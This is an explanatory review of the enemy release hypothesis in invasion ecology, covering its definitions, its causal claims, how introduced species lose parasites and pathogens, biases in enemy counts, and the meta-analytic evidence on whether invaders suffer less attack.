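# The enemy release hypothesis and the evidence that invaders thrive by escaping their natural enemies

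## What enemy release means and what it claims

Some plants and animals that are scarce where they evolved become abundant, and sometimes dominant, after people carry them to another part of the world. This seems odd, because the newcomers have had no time to adapt to the local climate and soil and must compete with residents that have. According to the enemy release hypothesis, the best-known explanation, these species left behind the organisms that ate or infected them and kept their numbers low at home, and the organisms they met on arrival have not taken their place.

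Ecologists use *natural enemy* for any organism that feeds on or infects another. The term covers predators, herbivores, parasites, pathogens and parasitoids (insects whose larvae grow in or on a living host and kill it). It does not cover competitors. Perkins, Leger and Nowak (2011), in *Invasion triangle*, define an enemy as a member of the community that lowers another's growth, reproduction or survival by some means other than competition. The organism attacked is the *host*, a word that Colautti, Ricciardi and colleagues (2004), in *Is invasion success explained by the enemy release hypothesis?*, also use for prey.

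A *specialist* enemy attacks one species or a few close relatives, and a *generalist* attacks many unrelated species. The hypothesis depends largely on this difference. A beetle that can live only on one kind of thistle will be absent from a country where that thistle has never grown. Slugs, grasshoppers and soil fungi with broad diets live almost everywhere, and they can attack a new plant as soon as it comes up.

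An *introduced* species is one that people have moved, on purpose or by accident, beyond the region where it evolved. That region is its *native range*, and the region people moved it to is its *introduced range*. Most introduced species die out, stay rare, or settle in with little notice. An *invasive* species is an introduced species that spreads widely or becomes very abundant, though some authors, including Perkins and colleagues, reserve the word for those that also harm resident species. An explanation of invasion, such as the enemy release hypothesis, has to account for both the few introduced species that become invasive and the many that don't.

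### How the idea took shape

In 1915 the Swiss botanist Albert Thellung attributed, in passing, the spread of newly introduced plants to the absence of their natural competitors and often of "certain enemies" as well. Heger, Jeschke and colleagues translated the passage from German in *Hypothesis Description* (2024). Most authors start the history later, with the English ecologist Charles Elton and his 1958 book *The Ecology of Invasions by Animals and Plants*. For example, *Enemy release from the effects of generalist granivores can facilitate Bromus tectorum*, a study of cheatgrass in the Great Basin Desert, credits Elton with proposing the idea and two later ecologists, Ryan Keane and Michael Crawley, with stating it explicitly. Elton also saw a difficulty with the idea. *Prey naïveté rather than enemy release dominates the relation of an invasive spider toward a native predator* notes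 that he wrote that a species which leaves its old predators and parasites behind immediately meets new potential enemies.

Keane and Crawley gave the hypothesis its usual form in 2002, in *Exotic plant invasions and the enemy release hypothesis*. They wrote about plants, and they expected an introduced plant to undergo a decrease in regulation by herbivores and other enemies and so to become more widespread and abundant. Their argument has three premises:

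- Natural enemies are important regulators of plant populations.
- Enemies do more harm to native plants than to introduced ones.
- Plants can turn a reduction in that harm into faster population growth.

By 2012, Jeschke and colleagues were using a much broader version of the hypothesis, in which the absence of enemies is a cause of invasion success for any kind of organism. In 2024, Heger and colleagues replaced this with "A reduced pressure by enemies in the non-native range contributes to invasion success." They dropped "absence" because an introduced species rarely has no enemies at all. By "pressure" they mean the combination of how many enemy species there are, how many individuals, and how much harm each does. They changed "is a cause of" to "contributes to" so that the sentence would fit a controlled vocabulary for recording hypotheses, not to weaken the claim.

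The same paper lists seven other names for the idea, among them "natural enemies hypothesis" and "enemy escape hypothesis", and sorts its meanings into eleven formal variants. Nine are causal. The other two only compare numbers of enemies, between invaders and natives or between an invader's native and introduced ranges, and a researcher could confirm both without learning whether having fewer enemies helped the invader. *Plant–Insect Interactions in Biological Invasions*, a later review from September 2026, includes in the hypothesis the claim that plants free of their enemies shift resources from defence to growth and reproduction. Keane and Crawley's premises don't require this shift, because a plant could benefit from losing its enemies while keeping all its defences.

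### Five claims

Heger (2022), in *What are ecological mechanisms?*, recommends writing the hypothesis out as a chain of causal steps, so that its hidden assumptions come into the open where researchers can test them. Written out that way, the argument comes to five claims about an invasive species:

1. Enemies hold the species down in its native range.
2. The species loses those enemies in the move.
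3. Resident enemies in the introduced range do not replace them, so the species suffers less attack than it did at home and less than its native competitors do.
4. Lighter attack raises its population growth.
5. This explains why it, and not other introduced species, became invasive.

Keane and Crawley's premises correspond to claim 1, half of claim 3, and claim 4. The remaining parts are needed to get from those premises to an explanation of invasions.

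Claim 1 requires enemies to regulate a population, which means keeping its numbers from climbing. Damage alone isn't enough, since deer can nibble every plant in a meadow without changing how many plants it holds. Enemies regulate a population most reliably when their effect on it gets stronger as it gets denser. *Enemy escape*, a 2017 review of invasions and other cases where a population slips out of its enemies' control, gives two core assumptions that every case shares: enemies regulated the population beforehand, and some event was large or sudden enough to break that regulation. Ecologists argued over how often enemies regulate populations for much of the twentieth century, partly because they lacked long records. In one analysis that the review describes, Woiwod and Hanski looked for density dependence, meaning growth that slows as numbers rise. They found it in 69% of 94 aphid species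 and 29% of 263 moth species, and the shares rose to 84% and 57% when they left out records shorter than 20 years. Competition within a species produces the same pattern, though, so the figures don't show how much of the slowing was due to enemies. According to *Enemy escape*, ecologists now generally agree that enemies regulate many species much of the time. That makes the hypothesis plausible, but it doesn't show whether enemies regulated any particular invader. A bird whose numbers are limited at home by a shortage of nesting sites, for example, could lose all its parasites without becoming more numerous.

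Claim 3 contains two comparisons that require different data. A *biogeographical comparison* sets a species in its native range against the same species in its introduced range. A *community comparison* sets the introduced species against the native species living beside it. The two can give different results. Suppose insects destroy 40% of a plant's seeds in its native range and 20% in its introduced range, but only 10% of the seeds of the native plants around it. The plant has halved its losses but still loses more than its competitors, so a lighter load of enemies can't explain how it displaces them. *Exotic plants accumulate and share herbivores yet dominate communities via rapid growth* (2021) links the two kinds of release to the enemies' diets. Biogeographical release comes from losing insects that feed on one host species or a narrow group of its relatives. Community release depends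 on whether insects with broad diets do less damage to the introduced species than to the natives.

For claim 3 to hold, then, the invader must arrive without its old specialists, and specialists that live on related native species must switch to it slowly or not at all. The local generalists must also be unable to keep its numbers in check.

Heger describes the steps by which lighter attack can lead to a larger plant population. With fewer herbivores and parasites, a plant loses less tissue. It may then grow bigger and compete better with its neighbours, or it may reproduce more, which makes the population grow and spread faster. Heger also reports that most studies have tested whether invaders lose enemies, but only a minority have tested whether the invaders do better as a result.

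Claim 5 gets the least attention, and Colautti and colleagues challenge it most. Practically every introduced species, including harmless ones, loses some enemies in transit, so enemy loss alone can't distinguish a species that spreads across a continent from one that survives in only a few places. To test the claim, researchers have to compare release across introduced species that differ in success, or across populations of one species that differ in density. In their 2004 review, Colautti and colleagues found no study that had tested release in harmless introduced species.

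*Enemy escape* separates a general version of the hypothesis, about why invasive species as a group reach high densities, from a specific version about the success of one species. The general version can be true despite exceptions as long as its assumptions hold often, while the specific version requires every assumption to hold for that species.

### Losing enemies and gaining from it

The most common test of the hypothesis has been to count enemy species in the native and introduced ranges. Colautti and colleagues object that a lower count shows a reduction in enemies, which should not be called release without knowing what those enemies did to the host population. *Enemy loss* is a fall in the number of enemy species or in the share of individuals attacked. *Enemy release* is enemy loss that reduces harm and so raises the survival, reproduction or abundance of the introduced species.

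Fenbush, a shrub invented for this example, sets 1,000 seeds a year and has ten enemies in its native range. One is a weevil whose grubs eat 600 of the seeds, leaving 400. Another is a leaf beetle that does almost no damage, because fenbush leaves are bitter. But making the bitter compound uses up resources, and a fenbush that didn't make it could set 1,200 seeds. The other eight enemies are fungi that rarely infect the plant.

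Suppose settlers take fenbush overseas along with its weevil and its beetle, but none of the fungi. A survey would find two enemies instead of ten, a fall of 80%. But fenbush would not have been released from its enemies, because the weevil would still eat 600 seeds and 400 would still survive.

Now suppose that only the weevil stays behind. The number of enemies drops from ten to nine, which a survey might miss, yet 1,000 seeds survive in the first season instead of 400. Colautti and colleagues call this *regulatory release*. The host had little resistance to an enemy that seriously harmed it, and it benefits as soon as the enemy is gone.

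If the beetle alone stays behind, little changes at first, because it was taking almost nothing. Over time, though, the plants may make less of the bitter compound. Individual shrubs may put the resources into seed when nothing chews their leaves, or plants that inherit a weaker defence may leave more offspring and gradually take over. (A separate hypothesis, the evolution of increased competitive ability, or EICA, covers the evolutionary route.) Without the compound, fenbush sets 1,200 seeds, the weevil eats its usual 60%, and 480 survive. This slower and smaller gain is *compensatory release*. A species can have both kinds of release. A fenbush without weevil or beetle would eventually have 1,200 surviving seeds, three times what it had at home.

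Regulatory and compensatory release depend on nearly opposite assumptions about the native range. Regulatory release requires that enemies do real damage there, while compensatory release requires that they do little because the host spends resources on an effective defence. A researcher who sprayed fenbush with insecticide in its native range would therefore see a large response to the death of the weevils but no short-term response to the death of the beetles, and might wrongly conclude that the beetles were unimportant.

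Specialists are the enemies an invader is most likely to lose, but a host has often evolved good defences against a specialist it has long evolved alongside. Colautti and colleagues therefore expect that losing co-evolved specialists will lead mostly to compensatory release, and they doubt that this effect is big enough to make a species dominate a landscape. They also see a reason to expect the opposite. Sickly individuals are less likely to survive a voyage or be chosen by a plant importer, so the most damaging enemies may be the ones most likely to be left behind. Compensatory release can also fail to happen. If a native beetle in the new range also provokes fenbush into keeping its leaves bitter, the plant puts as much into defence as it did before.

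More seeds also don't necessarily mean more plants. If fenbush seedlings need bare ground and there is room for only a hundred, 1,000 seeds will produce no more shrubs than 400. Colautti and colleagues argue that when a plant's numbers depend on competition for limited resources, extra seeds may give it little advantage, even if an experiment clearly shows that each plant does better without its enemies.

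Brian and Catford (2023), in *A mechanistic framework of enemy release*, combine several of these ideas by describing the effect of release on an introduced species as the product of three factors: the impact of its enemies, their diversity, and the host's adaptation to the change. The example of fenbush without its eight fungi shows why diversity can't substitute for the other two factors.

### Neighbouring and opposing ideas

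Enemy release differs from *ecological release*, although Heger and colleagues list "ecological release hypothesis" among its synonyms. Herrmann, Stroud and Losos (2021), in *The Evolution of 'Ecological Release' into the 21st Century*, trace the term to the expansion of a species' niche (the range of foods, habitats and conditions it uses) after competition from other species falls. They found that later definitions varied widely and proposed a common one, in which a niche expands or shifts when a constraining interaction with another species weakens or disappears. On that definition, losing a predator can also cause ecological release. The term describes a change in how a species lives, such as a lizard starting to forage in the open once nothing hunts it there. Enemy release concerns how much harm enemies do to a species and how numerous it becomes. An invader could multiply a hundredfold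 after losing its enemies without changing its food or habitat.

*Biotic resistance* is the limit that resident species place on a newcomer by competing with it or attacking it. Maron and Vilà (2001) write in *When do herbivores affect plant invasion?* that ecologists cite two long-standing ideas, the natural enemies hypothesis when an introduced species succeeds and biotic resistance when it fails. The two make opposite predictions about generalist enemies. Resident generalists should harm the newcomer less than they harm native species under enemy release, but more under biotic resistance, since the newcomer has never had to defend itself against them.

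Colautti and colleagues extend the second line of thought with their *increased susceptibility hypothesis*. A small founding population may carry only part of the genetic diversity that protected its ancestors from disease, and it faces enemies it has never met. It may therefore have fewer kinds of enemy than it did at home but suffer more from them. A count of enemy species would then suggest release even though the species was worse off.

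The *enemy of my enemy* hypothesis holds that an invader can benefit from an enemy that came along, because that enemy hurts native species more than it hurts the host that evolved with it. The invader then moves into the space the native species leave. American signal crayfish brought a fungal parasite to Europe that wiped out most populations of native crayfish. In Britain, a virus that arrived with introduced grey squirrels appears to be behind their replacement of native red squirrels. On Guam, the shared enemy was a predator, the brown tree snake. It could live on introduced lizards that had evolved alongside it while it helped to eliminate more than a dozen species of native birds, reptiles and bats. *Opposing Effects of Native and Exotic Herbivores on Plant Invasions* (Parker, Burkepile and Hay, 2006), a field meta-analysis relevant to both this hypothesis and biotic resistance, found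 that native herbivores suppressed introduced plants and that introduced herbivores helped them.

Colautti and colleagues treat the "enemy of my enemy" hypothesis as a special case of a wider *enemy inversion hypothesis*, in which an enemy's effect on its host weakens or reverses in the new community because the climate or the surrounding species differ. This can happen even if the enemy still attacks the host.

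Enemy release and the enemy-of-my-enemy mechanism are hard to tell apart in the field, because under either one a survey can find more damage on native plants than on introduced ones. To separate the mechanisms, researchers need to know which enemies are themselves introduced, but Colautti and colleagues found that the community comparisons that covered several enemies usually did not make that distinction.

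## How introduced species lose parasites, pathogens and predators

Claim 2 is that a species loses its enemies when it is moved to a new place. Predators stay behind unless people move them too, so sparrows shipped overseas are separated from their hawks. Parasites and pathogens are harder to lose because they can travel in or on the host, and most of the counts below concern them.

### Ways to lose an enemy

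An introduced species can lose a parasite by chance, because the few individuals shipped may all be uninfected. If a worm infects 5% of the birds in a district and a collector ships 20 of them, the chance that all 20 are free of the worm is 0.95^20, or about 36%. With 100 birds, it drops to 0.6%. If the worm infected half the birds, the chance that all 20 would be free of it is about one in a million. Chance can therefore remove rare parasites from small shipments, but it rarely removes common ones. Colautti and colleagues doubt that losing rare parasites helps the host much, since the most common enemies typically have the greatest effects.

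This calculation assumes that each bird is an independent draw. If the collector nets all 20 birds from a single flock, and birds in a flock tend to share infections, the sample is more like one draw, and the chance that every bird is uninfected rises from 36% towards 95%.

A parasite that gets on board may not survive the journey. Infected animals can die on the way, along with their parasites, and conditions in a ship's hold can kill the parasites directly.

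Many species are transported at an early stage of life. A plant shipped as seed leaves behind everything that lives only on leaves, stems or roots. Colautti and colleagues note that the drifting larvae of zebra mussels can lack the parasites of the adults. The same thing happens when species spread naturally. Most reef fish spread as larvae, which carry far fewer parasites than adult fish, according to *A Few Good Reasons Why Species-Area Relationships Do Not Work for Parasites*.

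Introduced species can also lose diseases after they arrive, because a newly landed population is usually sparse. In simple models of disease, the number of new infections that each infected animal causes is *b* × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of hosts per square kilometre, *D* is the number of days an animal stays infectious, and *b* is the daily chance that it infects any given neighbour. If *b* is 0.003 and *D* is 10, each infection leads to three more at 100 animals per square kilometre, and the disease spreads. At 33 animals per square kilometre, each infection leads to about one more. If settlers release only 20 animals per square kilometre, each infection leads to an average of 0.6 more, so ten infected animals infect six, those six infect three or four, and the disease dies out after about 15 new cases, even if none of the hosts are resistant.

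Lafferty, Smith and colleagues, in *The Role of Infectious Diseases in Natural Communities*, treat this threshold as key to understanding parasite loss, because introduced species usually go through a stage of very low numbers. If the 20 animals breed fast enough to pass 33 per square kilometre before the last case clears up, the disease starts spreading again. A parasite that can also live on resident species does not depend on the newcomer's density.

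Some parasites, such as flukes (trematodes), need more than one kind of host. Flukes typically spend part of their lives in a snail and part in another animal, and they can't complete the cycle where either is missing. Blakeslee, Haram and colleagues (2019), in *Founder effects and species introductions*, looked for genetic signs of this difficulty in four flukes of the eastern mudsnail and in the snail itself, which people carried with oysters from the Atlantic to the Pacific coast of North America. A population descended from few founders has little genetic diversity. *An evolutionary perspective on marine invasions*, an overview of the work, reports that the introduced snails had lost little diversity, probably because many arrived on many occasions, while all four flukes showed strong signs of having had few founders. These signs were weaker in flukes that mature in birds than in those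 that mature in fish, so how well a fluke establishes itself seems to depend on its later hosts as well as on the snail.

Parasites that need only one host should survive introductions better, and one group does. *Gyrodactylus spp. diversity in native and introduced minnow (Phoxinus phoxinus) populations* compared *Gyrodactylus* in native and introduced minnows. These small flatworms pass directly from fish to fish. The introduced minnows carried about as many *Gyrodactylus* species as the native ones and were just as likely to be infected. An earlier survey of the minnows' internal parasites also found no loss.

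Several of these routes work best when few individuals make the journey. However, *Parasites as Drivers and Passengers of Human-Mediated Biological Invasions* reports that species are consistently more likely to establish themselves, and spread further, when people release more individuals. If losing parasites were the main reason newcomers could settle, small introductions should succeed more often than large ones. Small groups die out through accidents, bad seasons and failure to find mates, and the benefit of losing parasites doesn't make up for these risks. Parasite loss may still matter for how a species does once it has settled.

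### Counting what is missing

In February 2003, two large studies in the same issue of *Nature* counted the enemies that introduced species had lost. One, by Mark Torchin and colleagues, compared the parasites of 26 animal species, from molluscs to mammals, in their native and introduced ranges. According to *Researchers Find Invasive Species Are Healthy Species*, a university press release (Gallessich, 2003), a species had an average of 16 parasite species in its native range, brought fewer than three of them to its new range, and picked up about four new ones there. Native populations thus had about twice as many parasite species as introduced ones, and a larger share of their members were infected.

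Charles Mitchell and Alison Power did the same for plants. They drew 473 species at random from the European flowering plants that grow wild in the United States, then searched online databases for every virus and every rust, smut and powdery mildew fungus reported to infect each plant naturally (Mitchell, Blumenthal and colleagues 2010, *Controls on pathogen species richness in plants’ introduced and native ranges*). The 401 species that are not crops had 90% fewer recorded fungi in the United States than in Europe. The drop was 64% for the 72 crops, and only 24% for viruses. The virus figure is based on few records, since the average plant had only about half a virus species recorded in Europe.

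Lafferty and colleagues compare these counts with an older count for insects. They express each species' loss as a share of what it had in its native range.

| Group | Species compared | Fall in number of enemy species | Fall in share of individuals infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 473 | 77% | no data |
| Insects | 87 | 63% | 60% |
| Crustaceans | 3 | 86% | 93% |
| Fishes | 6 | 76% | 89% |
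| Amphibians and reptiles | 3 | 57% | 38% |
| Molluscs | 7 | 56% | 44% |
| Birds | 3 | 36% | 41% |
| Mammals | 4 | 29% | 12% |

Every group lost enemies. Three or four species per group are too few to link the groups' ranking to differences in how they travel, such as the fact that many crustaceans can travel as larvae and no mammal can. Lafferty and colleagues label the last two columns "parasite release", but the figures measure only enemy loss. Whether introduced plants and animals suffer less damage is a separate question (see "Are introduced species attacked less than natives and less than at home?").

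Mitchell and Power also found that, among the harmful plants in their sample, those that had lost a larger share of their pathogens appeared more widely on official lists of damaging weeds. This is one of the few early results that bear on why some introduced species cause trouble and others don't. However, it is a correlation, and Colautti and colleagues object that officials define words such as "noxious" poorly and inconsistently. Uneven research is a less likely explanation, because botanists presumably study notorious weeds more than harmless ones, which should lengthen the lists of their known pathogens and hide the pattern.

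### Where the lice of New Zealand's birds went

Counting the parasites that an introduced species lacks doesn't show how it lost them. Researchers also need to know how many founders there were and what they carried, and such records rarely exist. New Zealand is an exception, because historical sources give the number of birds released for most of the bird species introduced there. In *Parasites lost*, MacLeod, Paterson and colleagues (2010) combined these numbers with data on chewing lice, which live on the bird's body, need no second host, and pass mostly from parent to chick.

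A louse species could fail to establish in New Zealand with its introduced bird hosts in three ways. It *missed the boat* if no founding bird carried it. It *sank with the boat* if it arrived but all its host species died out there. It was *lost overboard* if it arrived and a host species established, but the louse still died out.

MacLeod and colleagues estimated how many louse species "missed the boat", meaning that they were absent from the birds released in New Zealand. They used the notebooks of the collector Richard Meinertzhagen, which record the presence or absence of lice on 2,741 birds of 45 species outside New Zealand. For each bird species, a computer randomly drew as many birds from the notebooks as people had released in New Zealand and checked which lice they carried. It did this 1,000 times, and the share of runs in which a louse species was absent is its estimated probability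 of missing the boat. Meinertzhagen's reliability is in doubt because other researchers have exposed some of his bird specimens as frauds. MacLeod and colleagues argue that those cases mostly concern rare strays in Asia. They used only fairly common birds and checked the louse records against his surviving slides.

Of 109 louse species found on these birds in the rest of the world, 33 live in New Zealand. The estimates for the other 76 are:

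- 12% of the 109 missed the boat.
- 38% sank with it.
- 20% were lost overboard.

The largest group of missing lice died out along with their hosts, so their loss was not enemy release. The overall loss of 70% therefore overstates escape, because it includes the parasites of birds that failed to establish.

The relevant lice are the 58 species with at least one host that settled, and 25 of them (43%) are missing. Only about 5% of the 58 were left behind when their hosts were shipped, and the releases were large enough to explain why so few were, with 354 chaffinches, 701 starlings and 785 blackbirds. Nearly all the other missing species set out with their hosts and then died out, but MacLeod and colleagues can't separate deaths at sea from deaths after landing.

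MacLeod and colleagues then asked which lice persisted. The number of lice that arrived made no clear difference, nor did how much they clustered on a few birds. Lice did better on large birds, which tend to live longer, and there was some evidence that they did better where people had released more birds. The sedentary suborder of lice also did better than the more mobile one, which was less expected because mobile lice should spread more easily. MacLeod and colleagues suggest that when birds are scarce, a louse that leaves its host is likely to die before it finds another. This resembles the density threshold, except that a parasite can survive the years when hosts are scarce by staying on its host until there are chicks to move to.

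Lice travel well, so losses may be higher than about 40% for parasites that need a snail or a mosquito to complete their life cycles. The simulation also treats the exported birds as a random sample. If dealers picked healthy birds with few lice, more louse species were left behind than it estimates.

### Are the losses real?

Both *Nature* counts relied on published records, so they were affected by how unevenly people had searched for parasites. According to Colautti and colleagues, only five of 26 randomly chosen studies on the parasites of rats, rabbits and mosquitofish, which people have spread around the world, dealt with the introduced range. The arithmetic of the 20 birds applies to surveys too. If a parasite infects 5% of a population, a survey of 20 animals will miss it 36% of the time, while a survey of 200 will almost never miss it. If 200 animals are examined at home and 20 abroad,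 a parasite that was introduced with its host can appear to have been lost.

In 2010, Mitchell and colleagues accounted for research effort in the 124 plant species for which they had enough information, estimating it by the number of publications on each plant in each range. This improved their statistical models but didn't change the results much. Even the plants that had been in North America longest, for about 400 years, had 60% fewer reported pathogens there than in Europe. (Plants gain pathogens over the centuries, as described in "How invaders gain new enemies over time".) However, the number of publications on a plant doesn't directly measure how much people have searched for its diseases. The models also mainly explain why some plants have lost more pathogens than others, and don't give a new figure for the average loss with research effort held equal.

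A better way to avoid bias from uneven publication is to look for the same parasites by the same method in both ranges. *Diversity, Loss, and Gain of Malaria Parasites in a Globally Invasive Bird* did this with blood samples from house sparrows at 58 sites on six continents. The sparrows in newly colonised regions had not kept the malaria parasites and related blood parasites of their native range.

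The second objection is that comparing lists of enemies can overstate the loss. A plant might have 40 kinds of enemy across Europe but only 12 in any one valley. If settlers take seedlings from one valley and all 12 enemies go with them, a comparison with the European list shows a loss of 28 out of 40, or 70%, even though the plants abroad face the same enemies as their parents did. Colautti and colleagues call this distortion *propagule bias*, a propagule being any individual or seed that can start a new population. They add that the source population may lie outside the native range. Most foreign aquatic species in the North American Great Lakes probably came from populations that had already invaded north-western Europe, along the main shipping routes.

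A species with a wide range also encounters more enemies. Colautti and colleagues cite two studies of plants in which range size predicted the number of enemies better than whether the plant was native or introduced. Mitchell and Power had allowed for range size and still found fewer pathogens in America than in Europe on plants with ranges of similar size. Torchin's team averaged its counts over separate populations instead of adding them up across a whole range. This removes only part of the distortion, because the founders may have come from a population that was far from average.

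An apparent loss of parasites can disappear when researchers trace where the founders came from. Starlings in North America were thought to have escaped many of their parasitic worms. In *Realized vs apparent reduction in enemies of the European starling*, Colautti, Muirhead and colleagues (2005) took into account that the founding birds were probably not a random selection from across Eurasia. They found no evidence that the introduced populations had fewer species of worm.

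The New Zealand lice showed a different pattern. MacLeod and colleagues repeated their analysis using only the birds that Meinertzhagen had examined in Britain and Ireland, where most of New Zealand's introduced birds came from. This cut the list of candidate lice from 109 species to 64. The proportion that had not been on the shipped birds fell from 12% to 5%, as propagule bias predicts, because some lice on the longer list had never lived near the ports. But among lice whose hosts settled, the proportion missing from New Zealand fell only from 43% to 41%. Most of those lice had been on the birds, so a more accurate list of candidates could not explain their absence.

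## Are introduced species attacked less than natives and less than at home?

The missing lice and fungi show that introduced species arrive with fewer kinds of enemy. Claim 3 is that enemies in the new range harm an introduced species less than its old enemies did at home, and less than they harm the native species it competes with. Ecologists have tested both parts hundreds of times, mostly on plants, and the results depend heavily on which comparison they make and what they count.

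### What each comparison can miss

A biogeographical comparison looks at the same species in its native and introduced ranges. This avoids a large source of error, because groups of plants differ greatly in how many insects eat them. But the climate, soil and surrounding species also differ between the ranges. If leaf-eating insects are scarce throughout the introduced range, an introduced plant will lose less leaf there than at home, but the native plants around it will also lose little.

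A community comparison looks at introduced and native plants growing in the same place. They face the same weather and insects, but the result can depend on which plants the researchers choose. In *A review and meta-analysis of the enemy release hypothesis*, Meijer, Schilthuizen and colleagues (2016) advise comparing introduced plants with natives of the same genus, or else covering a large part of a region's flora. For one of their own datasets, Kim Meijer shook low branches over a sheet for ten seconds each in three woods in the north of the Netherlands and counted the plant-eating insects that fell. Eight native trees and shrubs yielded slightly more insects than four introduced ones, but the difference was well within the range of chance. Insects could have moved onto the introduced black cherry and red oak from close relatives among the eight natives, whereas the introduced black locust,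 a member of the pea family, had no close relatives among them.

An introduced plant can be attacked less than it is at home and less than its native neighbours without benefiting from enemy release. Suppose a plant with tough leaves loses 4% of its leaf area to insects at home, where its neighbours lose 8%. Abroad it loses 3%, and its new neighbours lose 6%. A biogeographical comparison finds less damage abroad than at home, and a community comparison finds less damage to the introduced plant than to the natives. But the new range has fewer plant-eating insects, and tough leaves halve the damage in both places. The plant already had this advantage over its neighbours at home, so it can't explain why the plant is more abundant abroad.

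Researchers can rule this out by measuring the neighbours in both ranges. Meijer and colleagues suggest that making both comparisons at once may be the best way to test the hypothesis, but they found very few studies that had done it. Colautti and colleagues noted the same shortage in 2004. Nearly all the evidence below therefore comes from only one of the two comparisons.

### From counting votes to averaging effects

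The simplest way to combine studies that disagree is to count how many support the hypothesis and how many don't. This vote count gives a study of one pair of shrubs as much weight as a study of 700 species, and it ignores how large the differences were. It can also be badly wrong when studies are small. If ten studies each find slightly less damage on introduced plants, but none of the differences is big enough to rule out chance, the count will be ten to nil against the hypothesis, although the ten studies together are good evidence for it.

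A *meta-analysis* turns the result of each study into a number on a common scale, called an effect size, and averages those numbers. A common effect size for this kind of question is the *log response ratio*:

ln (attack on the introduced population ÷ attack on the comparison population)

Biogeographical comparisons are between an introduced population and the same species at home, while community comparisons are between an introduced population and nearby native species. If a thistle loses 10% of its leaf area at home and 3% abroad, the ratio of damage abroad to damage at home is 0.30, and its natural logarithm is about −1.20. Attack at 57% of the comparison level gives about −0.56. Zero means equal attack, and a positive number means that the introduced population is attacked more.

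Logarithms treat halving and doubling as equal and opposite changes. If one species suffers half as much attack abroad as at home and another suffers twice as much, the ratios are 0.5 and 2, and their average of 1.25 wrongly suggests that introduction raises attack by a quarter. The logarithms are −0.69 and +0.69, which average zero. Logarithms also make the tough-leaved plant's case easy to interpret. Its log ratio to its neighbours is −0.69 both at home and abroad, so the move did not change how much it is attacked relative to them.

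Studies with many samples and little scatter deserve more weight. For each study, the uncertainty of the log ratio is roughly

*v* = *s*₁² ÷ (*n*₁ × *m*₁²) + *s*₂² ÷ (*n*₂ × *m*₂²)

where *m* is the average attack in each population, *s* is the standard deviation (a measure of how much the samples vary), and *n* is the number of samples. The usual weight is 1/*v*. Take a large study with a log ratio of −1.20 and a *v* of 0.04, and a small one with a log ratio of −0.10 and a *v* of 0.25. Their weights are 25 and 4, and the weighted average is −1.05, or attack at 35% of the comparison level.

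That average makes sense only if both studies estimate the same quantity, which is unlikely if one is about thistles in Canada and the other about crabs in Portugal. A *random-effects* meta-analysis allows for this by adding a second variance for real differences between species and places. If the second variance is 0.50, the weights become 1.85 and 1.33, and the average becomes −0.74, or 48%. When real differences are large, small studies get nearly as much weight as big ones.

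The log ratio can't be calculated if an introduced population has no enemies, because zero has no logarithm. In that case, researchers add a small constant or use a statistical model that can handle zeros. Meijer and colleagues used a different effect size, the *standardised mean difference*, which is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A value of 0.67 means that the averages are two-thirds of a standard deviation apart. Converting this value to a percentage requires knowing how much the species vary. Their analysis also needed at least two plant species on each side, because a standard deviation can't be calculated from one species.

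### What the syntheses found

In a vote count of 25 studies from the preceding ten years, Colautti and colleagues found that 15 (60%) generally supported the hypothesis. Most of that support came from biogeographical studies, which compare a species' native and introduced ranges. Of these 12 studies, 11 supported the hypothesis at least in part. Of the 13 community studies, which compare introduced and native species in the same place, only four supported it, while five found no difference and four found the opposite.

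Of the 13 community studies, six compared a single introduced plant with a single native, and four of those six supported the hypothesis. None of the seven that covered more species did. In one of these, Agrawal and Kotanen grew 15 pairs of related native and introduced plants in a *common garden*, a plot where all the species share the same conditions. Some of the introduced plants suffered less from herbivores than their native relatives, but overall the introduced plants tended to suffer more. The largest study, which covered 767 plants, found fewer kinds of pathogen on grasses native to the United States than on introduced ones. Colautti and colleagues suspected that researchers tend to study pairs in which they have already noticed that enemies seem to matter. They recommended starting from the assumption that introduced species are no more released from enemies than natives are.

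Liu and Stiling (2006), in *Testing the enemy release hypothesis*, combined many plant studies in a meta-analysis and found that, overall, herbivores damaged introduced plants less than natives. This need not contradict the vote count, since averaging across studies can reveal small differences that no single study could establish.

Part of the disagreement comes from researchers testing different claims under the same name. Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues (2012), in *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining*, sorted 106 published tests of enemy release by what they compared:

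- 45 compared introduced species with natives.
- 30 compared the same species in two ranges.
- 9 compared invasive introduced species with non-invasive ones.
- 22 asked whether introduced species profit from the absence of enemies.

Every test was judged by the same criteria, whatever its original verdict, because two teams with similar data can reach opposite conclusions if they use different versions of the hypothesis. A test counted against the hypothesis if its sample was large enough to detect a difference and it found none.

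Heger and Jeschke took this sorting further in 2014 and found more evidence against the hypothesis than for it, according to *When the novelty wears off*, an article on how invaders pass enemies to other plants. Invaders often had fewer pathogens than in their native range, but there was little evidence that they had fewer generalist pathogens than natives, suffered less damage or performed better.

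*Machine learning with the hierarchy‐of‐hypotheses (HoH) approach discovers novel pattern* used an algorithm to find which features of a study best predicted whether it supported the enemy release hypothesis. Of the 248 tests analysed, 105 supported the hypothesis, 101 cast doubt on it and 42 gave inconsistent results. The type of comparison was the best predictor. Only comparisons between the native and introduced ranges tended to support the hypothesis. Others, including comparisons with native species and comparisons between invasive and non-invasive introduced species, were more likely to cast doubt on it. Comparisons between invasive and non-invasive species bear most directly on claim 5.

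Meijer and colleagues wondered whether earlier reviews had mixed too many kinds of organism, so they restricted theirs to plants and plant-eating insects. They gathered 68 datasets from 44 articles published between 1974 and 2015, covering more than 700 plant species. They separately analysed the number of insect species on a plant, the number of individual insects, and the damage to leaves. They discarded eight datasets in which the figures for native and introduced plants came from different studies or different methods.

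| Measure | Native and introduced plants in the same place | The same plants in both ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Insect species | More on natives in 19 of 22 datasets; average difference significant | More at home in 11 of 11; average narrowly missed significance |
| Individual insects | More on natives in 10 of 14; average not significant | More at home in 3 of 4; average significant |
| Leaf damage | More on natives in 10 of 13; average not significant | More at home in 4 of 4; no average possible |

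In every cell of the table, most datasets point in the direction the hypothesis predicts. But in community comparisons only the number of insect species differed significantly, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Meijer and colleagues attribute this to the large share of plant-eating insects that are specialists.

The average difference in insect species between native and introduced ranges was not significant, but it rested on only four comparisons, too few to settle the matter. Meijer and colleagues had to leave out seven others because each covered only one plant species. All 11 comparisons found fewer insect species in the introduced range. If either direction were equally likely, all 11 would agree about once in a thousand times, though this figure overstates the evidence if researchers chose plants they already suspected of having few insects abroad.

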